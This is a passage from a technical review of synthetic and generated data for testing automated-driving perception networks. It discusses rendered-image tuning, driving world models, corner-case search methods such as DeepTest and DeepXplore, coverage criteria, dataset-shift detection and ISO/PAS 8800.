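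Tuning probably did little. The chapter says the settings barely changed, and most of the printed values are consistent with that. Noise went from 3 to 3.0000005 and gamma from 0.8 to 0.800001, but colour fringing dropped from 0.08 to 0.008. If that tenfold drop is real, the initial measurement of the fringing was very inaccurate. If one of the two fringing values is a misprint, the images before and after tuning were practically identical, and much of the extra 2.9 points could be chance variation between training runs. Hagn and Grau got nearly the same distribution of scores from six networks trained from different random starts, but those networks were trained on Cityscapes.

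Measuring the camera's settings first may not matter much. Tuning from random settings reached a distance of 26.58, almost the same as tuning from measured ones, though it took over 22 rounds instead of six. The chapter gives an mIoU of 45.76% for the random-start version, but the class scores in the same row average 47.15%. The final distance also differs between the abstract (27.48) and the table (26.48). The table is probably right, since its figure matches the reported reduction of 6.19.

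A more serious objection is that Hagn and Grau tuned the settings on the same 500 images they used for the final result. This can inflate the score, although five settings are unlikely to overfit 500 images by much. The tuned set was also closer than the plain one to four other real datasets, with the distance to Audi's A2D2 falling from 34.95 to 29.32, so camera effects seem to help in general. The Fréchet inception distance would not have shown this, because by that measure the camera effects moved the rendered images further from three of the five real datasets.

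Hagn and Grau needed labelled Cityscapes images to tune the settings, so even this method requires real data. They also didn't test whether rendered images help when added to real ones, which is the more practical question. Better rendering may matter less in that case. Detectors trained only on the rendered dataset in *RealDriveSim* (2025) scored 4.31 points higher at detecting cars in real KITTI images than those trained only on an older rendered dataset. The gap was only 1.59 points when the detectors also trained on real data.

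### Testing on scenes that no camera recorded

Synthetic training images are easy to judge because they only need to improve the network's performance on real images, even if they look odd. Synthetic test images must meet a stricter condition, because a failure on one counts only if the network would also fail on the same scene in reality. Otherwise, engineers waste time on a fault in the renderer. The opposite error, in which the network detects a rendered child running into the road but would miss a real one, is more dangerous.

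Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, a study with Houben among its authors, devised a way to check this condition:

1. Take real Cityscapes images with their labels.
2. Give only the labels to a generative model, which produces a new street image with the same layout.
3. Run the same segmentation network on both versions and compare its scores and errors.
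4. If they agree well enough, create label maps of rare situations in a simulator and let the same model turn them into images.

The fourth step is meant to avoid a second domain shift. Simulated images look different from real ones, but simulated label maps look much like real ones, so the generated images should resemble those that passed the check.

The correlation between the network's scores on real and generated images was 0.7 for both cars and people, which the authors called surprisingly strong. The score on the generated image therefore explains about half of the variation in the score on the real one. The correlation for the mIoU of whole images was only 0.40. It rose to 0.46 on a larger set of 15,000 video frames, which were labeled by other networks instead of people.

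A network can also score similarly on real and generated images but make different mistakes on them. Rosenzweig and colleagues described each region in the network's output by 35 measurements, such as its size and the uncertainty along its edges, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the input was real or generated. The classifier did this easily, and did even better when given only regions that were completely wrong. Nikolenko cites a similar result for motion estimation, where the average error was about the same for real and rendered images, but the errors occurred in different parts of the image.

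They then tried the fourth step with about 14,000 label maps from CARLA, a driving simulator. The network's mIoU on the resulting images was 19.6%, around seven points lower than on the generated Cityscapes images. This could mean that the simulated scenes were harder, or that the generative model handled unfamiliar label maps badly. The scenes have no real versions that could show which explanation is right. Any simulated test of rare events has the same problem, because engineers need the simulation for scenes they haven't recorded, and they have no real images of those scenes to check it against.

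### Driving world models

Generative models have improved much since then. A driving world model learns from large amounts of video how street scenes look and change, and can then generate new video from instructions. Ren and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA adapted such a model with about 20,000 hours of driving video. Their system takes a labelled recording and draws its lanes, road edges and the boxes around vehicles as a simple animation. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for instance from a clear night to fog. The world model then turns the animation and the new description into realistic video, which the original labels should still fit.

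They tested the result on lane detection with 2,800 real clips. The F1 score in the table combines the share of detected lanes that are correct with the share of actual lanes the network finds. Ordinary augmentation here means standard image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness, used in the same proportion as the generated clips.

| Training data | All clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
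| 2,000 real clips | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| With ordinary augmentation | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| With generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated clips helped most in rain and fog, but simple filters achieved about half of that gain. The benefit also shrinks as the amount of real data grows. When there were half as many generated clips as real ones, the improvement in fog was 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and 2.4% with 20,000.

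Ren and colleagues make a stronger claim for vehicle detection. They report that adding generated video to 1,000 real clips improved the detector about as much as increasing the number of real clips 9.3-fold. But they generated that video from the maps and bounding boxes of 52,000 other real recordings, which they don't count in the comparison. The method therefore makes better use of existing recordings and automatic labels, but it still needs many of both.

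Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*: earlier studies often trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, but compared it with one trained only on real data for half as long. When Zeng and colleagues gave the detector trained only on real data the same number of passes, it reached a mean average precision of 38.4% on nuScenes, while detectors that also used data from one of five earlier generators reached between 35.4% and 38.1%. The objection may also apply to part of the lane result, since adding generated clips made each training pass longer. The comparison with ordinary augmentation is fairer because both versions had the same number of extra clips.

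Their system, Dream4Drive, inserts 3D objects into recorded scenes and generates matching light and shadows. Adding 420 such images to 28,130 real ones raised precision from 36.1% to 40.7% after normal training, and from 43.1% to 44.5% after training three times as long. Inserting the objects without realistic light gave 40.1% and 43.1%, so realism made a clear difference only with longer training. With longer training, precision rose from 48.8% to 50.1% for pedestrians but fell by about a point each for bicycles and barriers.

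With 35 scenes instead of seven, precision after long training fell from 44.5% to 43.6%. Adding rainy and night-time versions of the original 420 images raised it slightly, to 44.8%. Using different 3D models of the same kinds of object made almost no difference, which suggests that the detector benefited from seeing objects in new places. These results are weak evidence about wheelchair users, since the test images contained mostly common objects.

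Generated images also lack the main advantage of rendering, which is that labels are correct by construction. A generative model receives the labels as instructions, but its output may not match them. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports generated scenes with pedestrians that did not match the instructions and objects in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. Style transfer can also leave images mislabeled. According to *ASTAD* (2026), the look of one class can spread to another when the real images that supply the style have no labels. A patch of road might then look like grass while its label remains "road". Hagn and Grau avoided GANs partly because they can add unrequested objects.

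Filtering removes some of the bad images. Ren and colleagues checked their clips for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and similar faults with a model that processes both video and text, and discarded 3% of the clips. The model's instructions covered visual quality but not whether the objects matched the boxes. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that training on clips that passed a quality check worked better than training on the same number of unfiltered ones. Those clips came from general video generators such as Sora and Veo 3, so the boxes had to be drawn on every frame in a separate step after generation.

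Visual quality is a poor guide to whether generated images can replace recorded ones in testing. Zeng and colleagues generated a complete copy of the nuScenes validation set and used it to test a detector trained on real images. Their videos had better quality scores than those of ten other generators, but the detector's precision was 24.4%, compared with 36.1% on the real set. They describe this as 82% of real performance, but they use a combined score that also counts errors in position, size and speed. Precision alone was 68% of its value on the real set. Testing this detector only on the generated set would show many failures that do not occur on the recordings.

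## How are corner cases and gaps in a dataset found?

Engineers have to find a gap in a dataset before they can fill it with recorded or generated images. They can look for inputs on which the network fails, or for situations missing from the dataset. Researchers call both "corner cases", which causes some confusion.

### Failure or rarity

Houben and colleagues use "corner case" for failures. According to *survAIval* (2023), the term has no standard definition, and most authors use it for driving situations that are rare but safety-critical.

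The survey gives no explicit reason for its choice, though it notes that something rare is not necessarily a corner case. The choice makes sense for safety work. A pedestrian in a grey coat in front of a grey wall is an everyday sight, but engineers need to know if the network misses that person. If the network detects a pedestrian in a carnival costume, that pedestrian poses no problem for the safety case, despite being rare.

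Under the survey's definition, each network has its own set of corner cases. Retraining may remove some failures and introduce others, so engineers have to search again. A list of rare situations stays useful for longer, and manufacturers can share it, but it doesn't show where their own network fails. Some later classifications include both kinds of corner case. *survAIval* describes one with three layers for what a human driver would find unusual and a fourth for cases caused by a model's lack of knowledge. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) matches detection methods to the levels of a similar system.

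Out-of-distribution inputs are a separate category. The network may handle the image of the costumed pedestrian correctly even if it is unlike anything in the training data, and may miss the grey pedestrian even if hundreds of training images look similar.

Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs adjust a network's confidence after training, while others train the network to be less confident on such inputs. A third approach trains an autoencoder on ordinary images, so that poor reconstruction signals an unfamiliar one. Most of this work concerned classifiers, which give one answer per image, but a street scene may contain a single unknown object among thousands of familiar pixels. The segmentation methods in the survey scored individual pixels and had no specific way to find whole objects. One detection method passed each located object to a second network, which could not catch objects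 that the first network had missed.

Gannamaneni and Rottmann left open whether methods based on uncertainty or generative models would work well for segmentation and object detection. A later chapter in the book by Fingscheidt and colleagues describes a segmentation method that searches for unknown objects where the class probabilities have high entropy, then uses those objects to suggest new classes. The method would still miss an object that the network confidently mistakes for road.

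### Four ways to search for failures

The survey describes four search methods, all from 2017 to 2020. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three networks that turn camera images into steering angles. They changed the brightness or contrast of recorded images, shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated or blurred them, or added fog or rain. Most of these changes should leave the correct steering angle about the same, so the human driver's recorded angle can also label the altered image.

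Small differences in steering are harmless, so they counted a failure only when

$$(\hat\theta - \theta')^2 > \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the driver's angle, $\theta'$ is the network's angle on the altered image, and MSE is its mean squared error on the original images. The angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. For a network with an MSE of 0.06 and $\lambda = 5$, an image counts as a failure only if the two angles differ by more than $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, or almost 14 degrees.

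With $\lambda = 5$, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 failures. After looking through the images, they judged 130 to be false alarms.

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations chosen to activate new neurons | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |

Rambo's failures in fog make up almost two thirds of the total, while Chauffeur has most of the failures in rain. The totals depend heavily on $\lambda$. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduces the number of failures in rain from 6,133 to 63, so the counts don't measure how often a car would fail.

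Of the simple changes, Tian and colleagues kept only those that left the network's average error nearly the same, because a large rotation can change the correct steering angle. But this filter also discards any change that makes the network steer wrongly on most images, a failure engineers would especially want to find. The method can't test how the network responds to a child running into the road unless a camera has already recorded such a scene.

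Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, needed no labels at all. They compared three networks that do the same job:

1. Start with an image on which the networks agree.
2. Calculate how changes to the pixels would affect each network's output.
3. Change the image so that one network's output moves away from the others', while also activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive.
4. Repeat until the networks disagree.

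Starting from 2,000 images, Pei and colleagues found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three driving networks just by making whole images lighter or darker. They caution that such counts are a poor measure of test quality, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause.

The method requires access to the networks' internals, and a disagreement does not show which network is wrong. It also misses any error that all three share. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much because most networks are built and trained independently. But their own driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design trained on the same dataset. The survey's verification section wrongly describes the method as using independent datasets. The redundancy experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that networks with the same training data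 share many of their errors.

Both methods alter single images. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) instead searches video for events that a network could not predict. It defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. The survey paraphrases this as an object detector failing to detect such an object, which is a different condition.

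Their system predicts each video frame from the previous ones and subtracts the prediction from the actual frame. A segmentation network then picks out people, vehicles and other mobile objects, and the system ignores errors everywhere else. It weights the remaining errors by their height in the image, as a rough substitute for distance:

$$\epsilon' = \sum_i e_i^2\left(1 - \frac{h_i}{H-1}\right)$$

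Here $e_i$ is the prediction error at pixel $i$, $h_i$ is the pixel's row counted from the bottom, and $H$ is the number of rows. Errors count fully in the bottom row, about half midway up, and not at all in the top row. Finally, the system rescales the scores so that the lowest in the video becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

On one demonstration video, the system gave its highest score to a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road in a bend. That result is sensible, but Bolte and colleagues had no labelled corner cases, so they could not measure misses or false alarms. Because the scores are rescaled, even an uneventful drive has a frame that scores 1. More seriously, if the segmentation network mistakes a pedestrian for road, the system sets the error there to zero, so it can overlook the kind of failure that the survey calls a corner case.

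A simulator avoids that problem because it records the true position of every object. *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (Hanhirova, Debner and colleagues, 2020) connects driving software to the CARLA driving simulator and compares the true state of the simulated world with what the software perceived. If the software reports that it is safe to drive while the simulator records a collision, the system saves the events leading up to the mismatch. The system can also detect answers that are correct but arrive too late.

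Hanhirova and colleagues measured only the system's speed, with one setup rendering up to 225 frames per second across six vehicles, and did not report how many corner cases it found. They call the search fundamentally random and say it cannot guarantee coverage. The search can only find failures in situations the simulator can produce, and some of those failures may be caused by the rendering. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) makes CARLA tests less random by scripting 32 corner cases with adjustable timing and traffic, and nine weather conditions. The tests are repeatable, but someone has to think of each situation first.

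### What counts as covered

To show that a dataset is complete, engineers need to measure its coverage, because searching for failures cannot show this. The survey's verification section lists three kinds of coverage, based on described features of the scene, the network's feature space, and its neurons.

Suppose engineers describe scenes by ten attributes, such as weather, time of day and clothing, with five values each. There are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations, far too many to record. Pairwise coverage only requires every pair of values from different attributes to occur together in at least one scene. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each scene contains 45 of these pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all.

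But suppose the network misses pedestrians only when they wear dark clothes on a rainy night. A dataset can show night with rain, night with dark clothes, and rain with dark clothes in three separate scenes. It then covers every pair of these conditions but never shows all three together. Forty scenes can contain at most 4,800 of the 15,000 possible triples of values.

*A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports that researchers considered pairwise coverage insufficient for mission-critical software. It cites a finding from NIST, the US standards institute, that combinations of at most four to six values trigger all failures. Covering every combination of six values in the example would take at least 15,625 scenes, which is feasible with a renderer. But that finding comes from conventional software, and a perception network may fail because of something not on the list of attributes. One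 image per combination is also very little. Pei and colleagues show a network that correctly turns left on one image but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Coverage also depends on how engineers divide up the attributes. *M³-Test* (2026) examines tests that alter both an image and a question about it. If each complete alteration counts as one value, two-way coverage requires every combination of image and question alterations. If alterations are instead split into their type and strength, a smaller set of tests can achieve two-way coverage. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the list of attributes and values used to calculate it. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes methods that use expert knowledge to decide which factors or combinations matter most.

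Feature-space coverage needs no such list. Engineers look for regions with few test images in the feature space of the network or of a substitute such as an autoencoder. This reveals a gap only if the features distinguish the missing cases from those in the dataset. If the network represents wheelchair users much like other pedestrians, a dataset without wheelchair users can look complete.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. Pei and colleagues introduced it by analogy with software testing, where engineers check which lines of code their tests have run. High coverage is very easy to achieve. Starting from 12 images, Pei's team activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers of their driving networks in about ten seconds. Tian and colleagues argued that neuron coverage tracks a network's behaviour, but its correlation with the steering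 angle was only about −0.1 in two of their three networks. *M³-Test* cites evidence that raising neuron coverage can fail to improve defect detection.

A stricter version counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. In *The Good and the Bad* (2022), another chapter of the book, Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues calculate that VGG-16, a common image classifier, has about 316,000 neurons but 8.2 billion such pairs. Testing them all is probably impractical, and some pairs may be impossible to activate.

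### Comparing whole datasets

Engineers who already have two datasets can ask whether the second contains anything unlike the first. Stage, Ries and colleagues tested ways of doing this in *Analysis and Comparison of Datasets by Leveraging Data Distributions in Latent Spaces* (2022), also in the book. They trained an autoencoder on one set of driving images, then measured how far each new image lay from its nearest neighbour in the training set's feature space. As an alternative, they measured how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the image. They compared the resulting distributions using the earth mover's distance, the measure that Hagn and Grau applied to segmentation scores:

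$$Q = \frac{\text{distance between familiar and new images}}{\text{distance between two halves of the familiar images}}$$

The familiar images were a validation set kept out of training. A value of $Q$ above 1 counted as a detected shift.

Four autoencoders, six measures and five shifts made 120 experiments. Three shifts went from sunny images of Oxford to snow, rain or night. The others went from the small town of Gaimersheim to Munich, and from Boston to Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Only three of the 24 combinations of autoencoder and measure detected every shift:

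| Autoencoder and measure | Snow | Rain | Night | Munich | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, z-score | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 1.76 | 2.50 |
| JointVAE, z-score | 3.00 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 1.31 | 2.97 |
| NVAE, reconstruction error | 8.92 | 5.00 | 10.42 | 1.57 | 1.32 |
| Combinations that detected the shift, out of 24 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 8 | 23 |

The z-score divides the distance in each feature by that feature's spread. The first combination barely passed on snow and rain, so Stage and colleagues recommend only the other two. NVAE gave the clearest results for weather and darkness but took about three and a half hours to train, compared with 50 minutes for JointVAE.

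The evidence for these recommendations is weak. Stage and colleagues chose the combinations on the same five shifts they used to test them, and held out no others. If each of the 24 combinations had detected shifts at random, at the rates in the last row, two or three would be expected to detect all five. The large values for NVAE are harder to attribute to chance, but the threshold of 1 is too low, because even without a shift, another sample of familiar images could easily lie slightly further away than the two halves lie from each other.

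A shift in the images also doesn't necessarily affect perception. Stage and colleagues expected little difference between Gaimersheim and Munich, and they did not test whether a perception network performed worse on any of the new images. Their method can help engineers choose which recordings to examine, but the engineers then have to run the network on those recordings and check its output.

### Searching by description, and what the standard asks

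Engineers can also search recordings with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. An engineer types a description such as "person in a wheelchair crossing at night", and the model ranks frames by how closely their features match those of the text. The engineer can then look for a missing combination of attributes without first labelling the whole archive. But someone has to think of the description, and a match does not show whether the perception network fails on that scene. If the model confuses wheelchairs with bicycles, the search may also return nothing even though the data contains such scenes.

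Such a search therefore needs testing too. *M³-Test* deals with visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. It evaluates a set of tests by the failures they expose on altered versions of inputs the model had handled correctly, rather than by input coverage alone. A search of driving recordings could be tested in a similar way, by counting how many new perception failures it finds for a given amount of labelling, compared with a random selection of frames.

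ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, places this work in a dataset life cycle. Manufacturers derive data requirements from the AI system's safety requirements, then design and build the dataset, verify and validate it, and maintain it as conditions change. They also analyse how faults in the data, such as missing situations or wrong labels, could lead to unsafe behaviour. The specification sets no universal number of images or percentage of coverage, so a manufacturer that relies on pairwise coverage has to justify both the criterion and the list of attributes.
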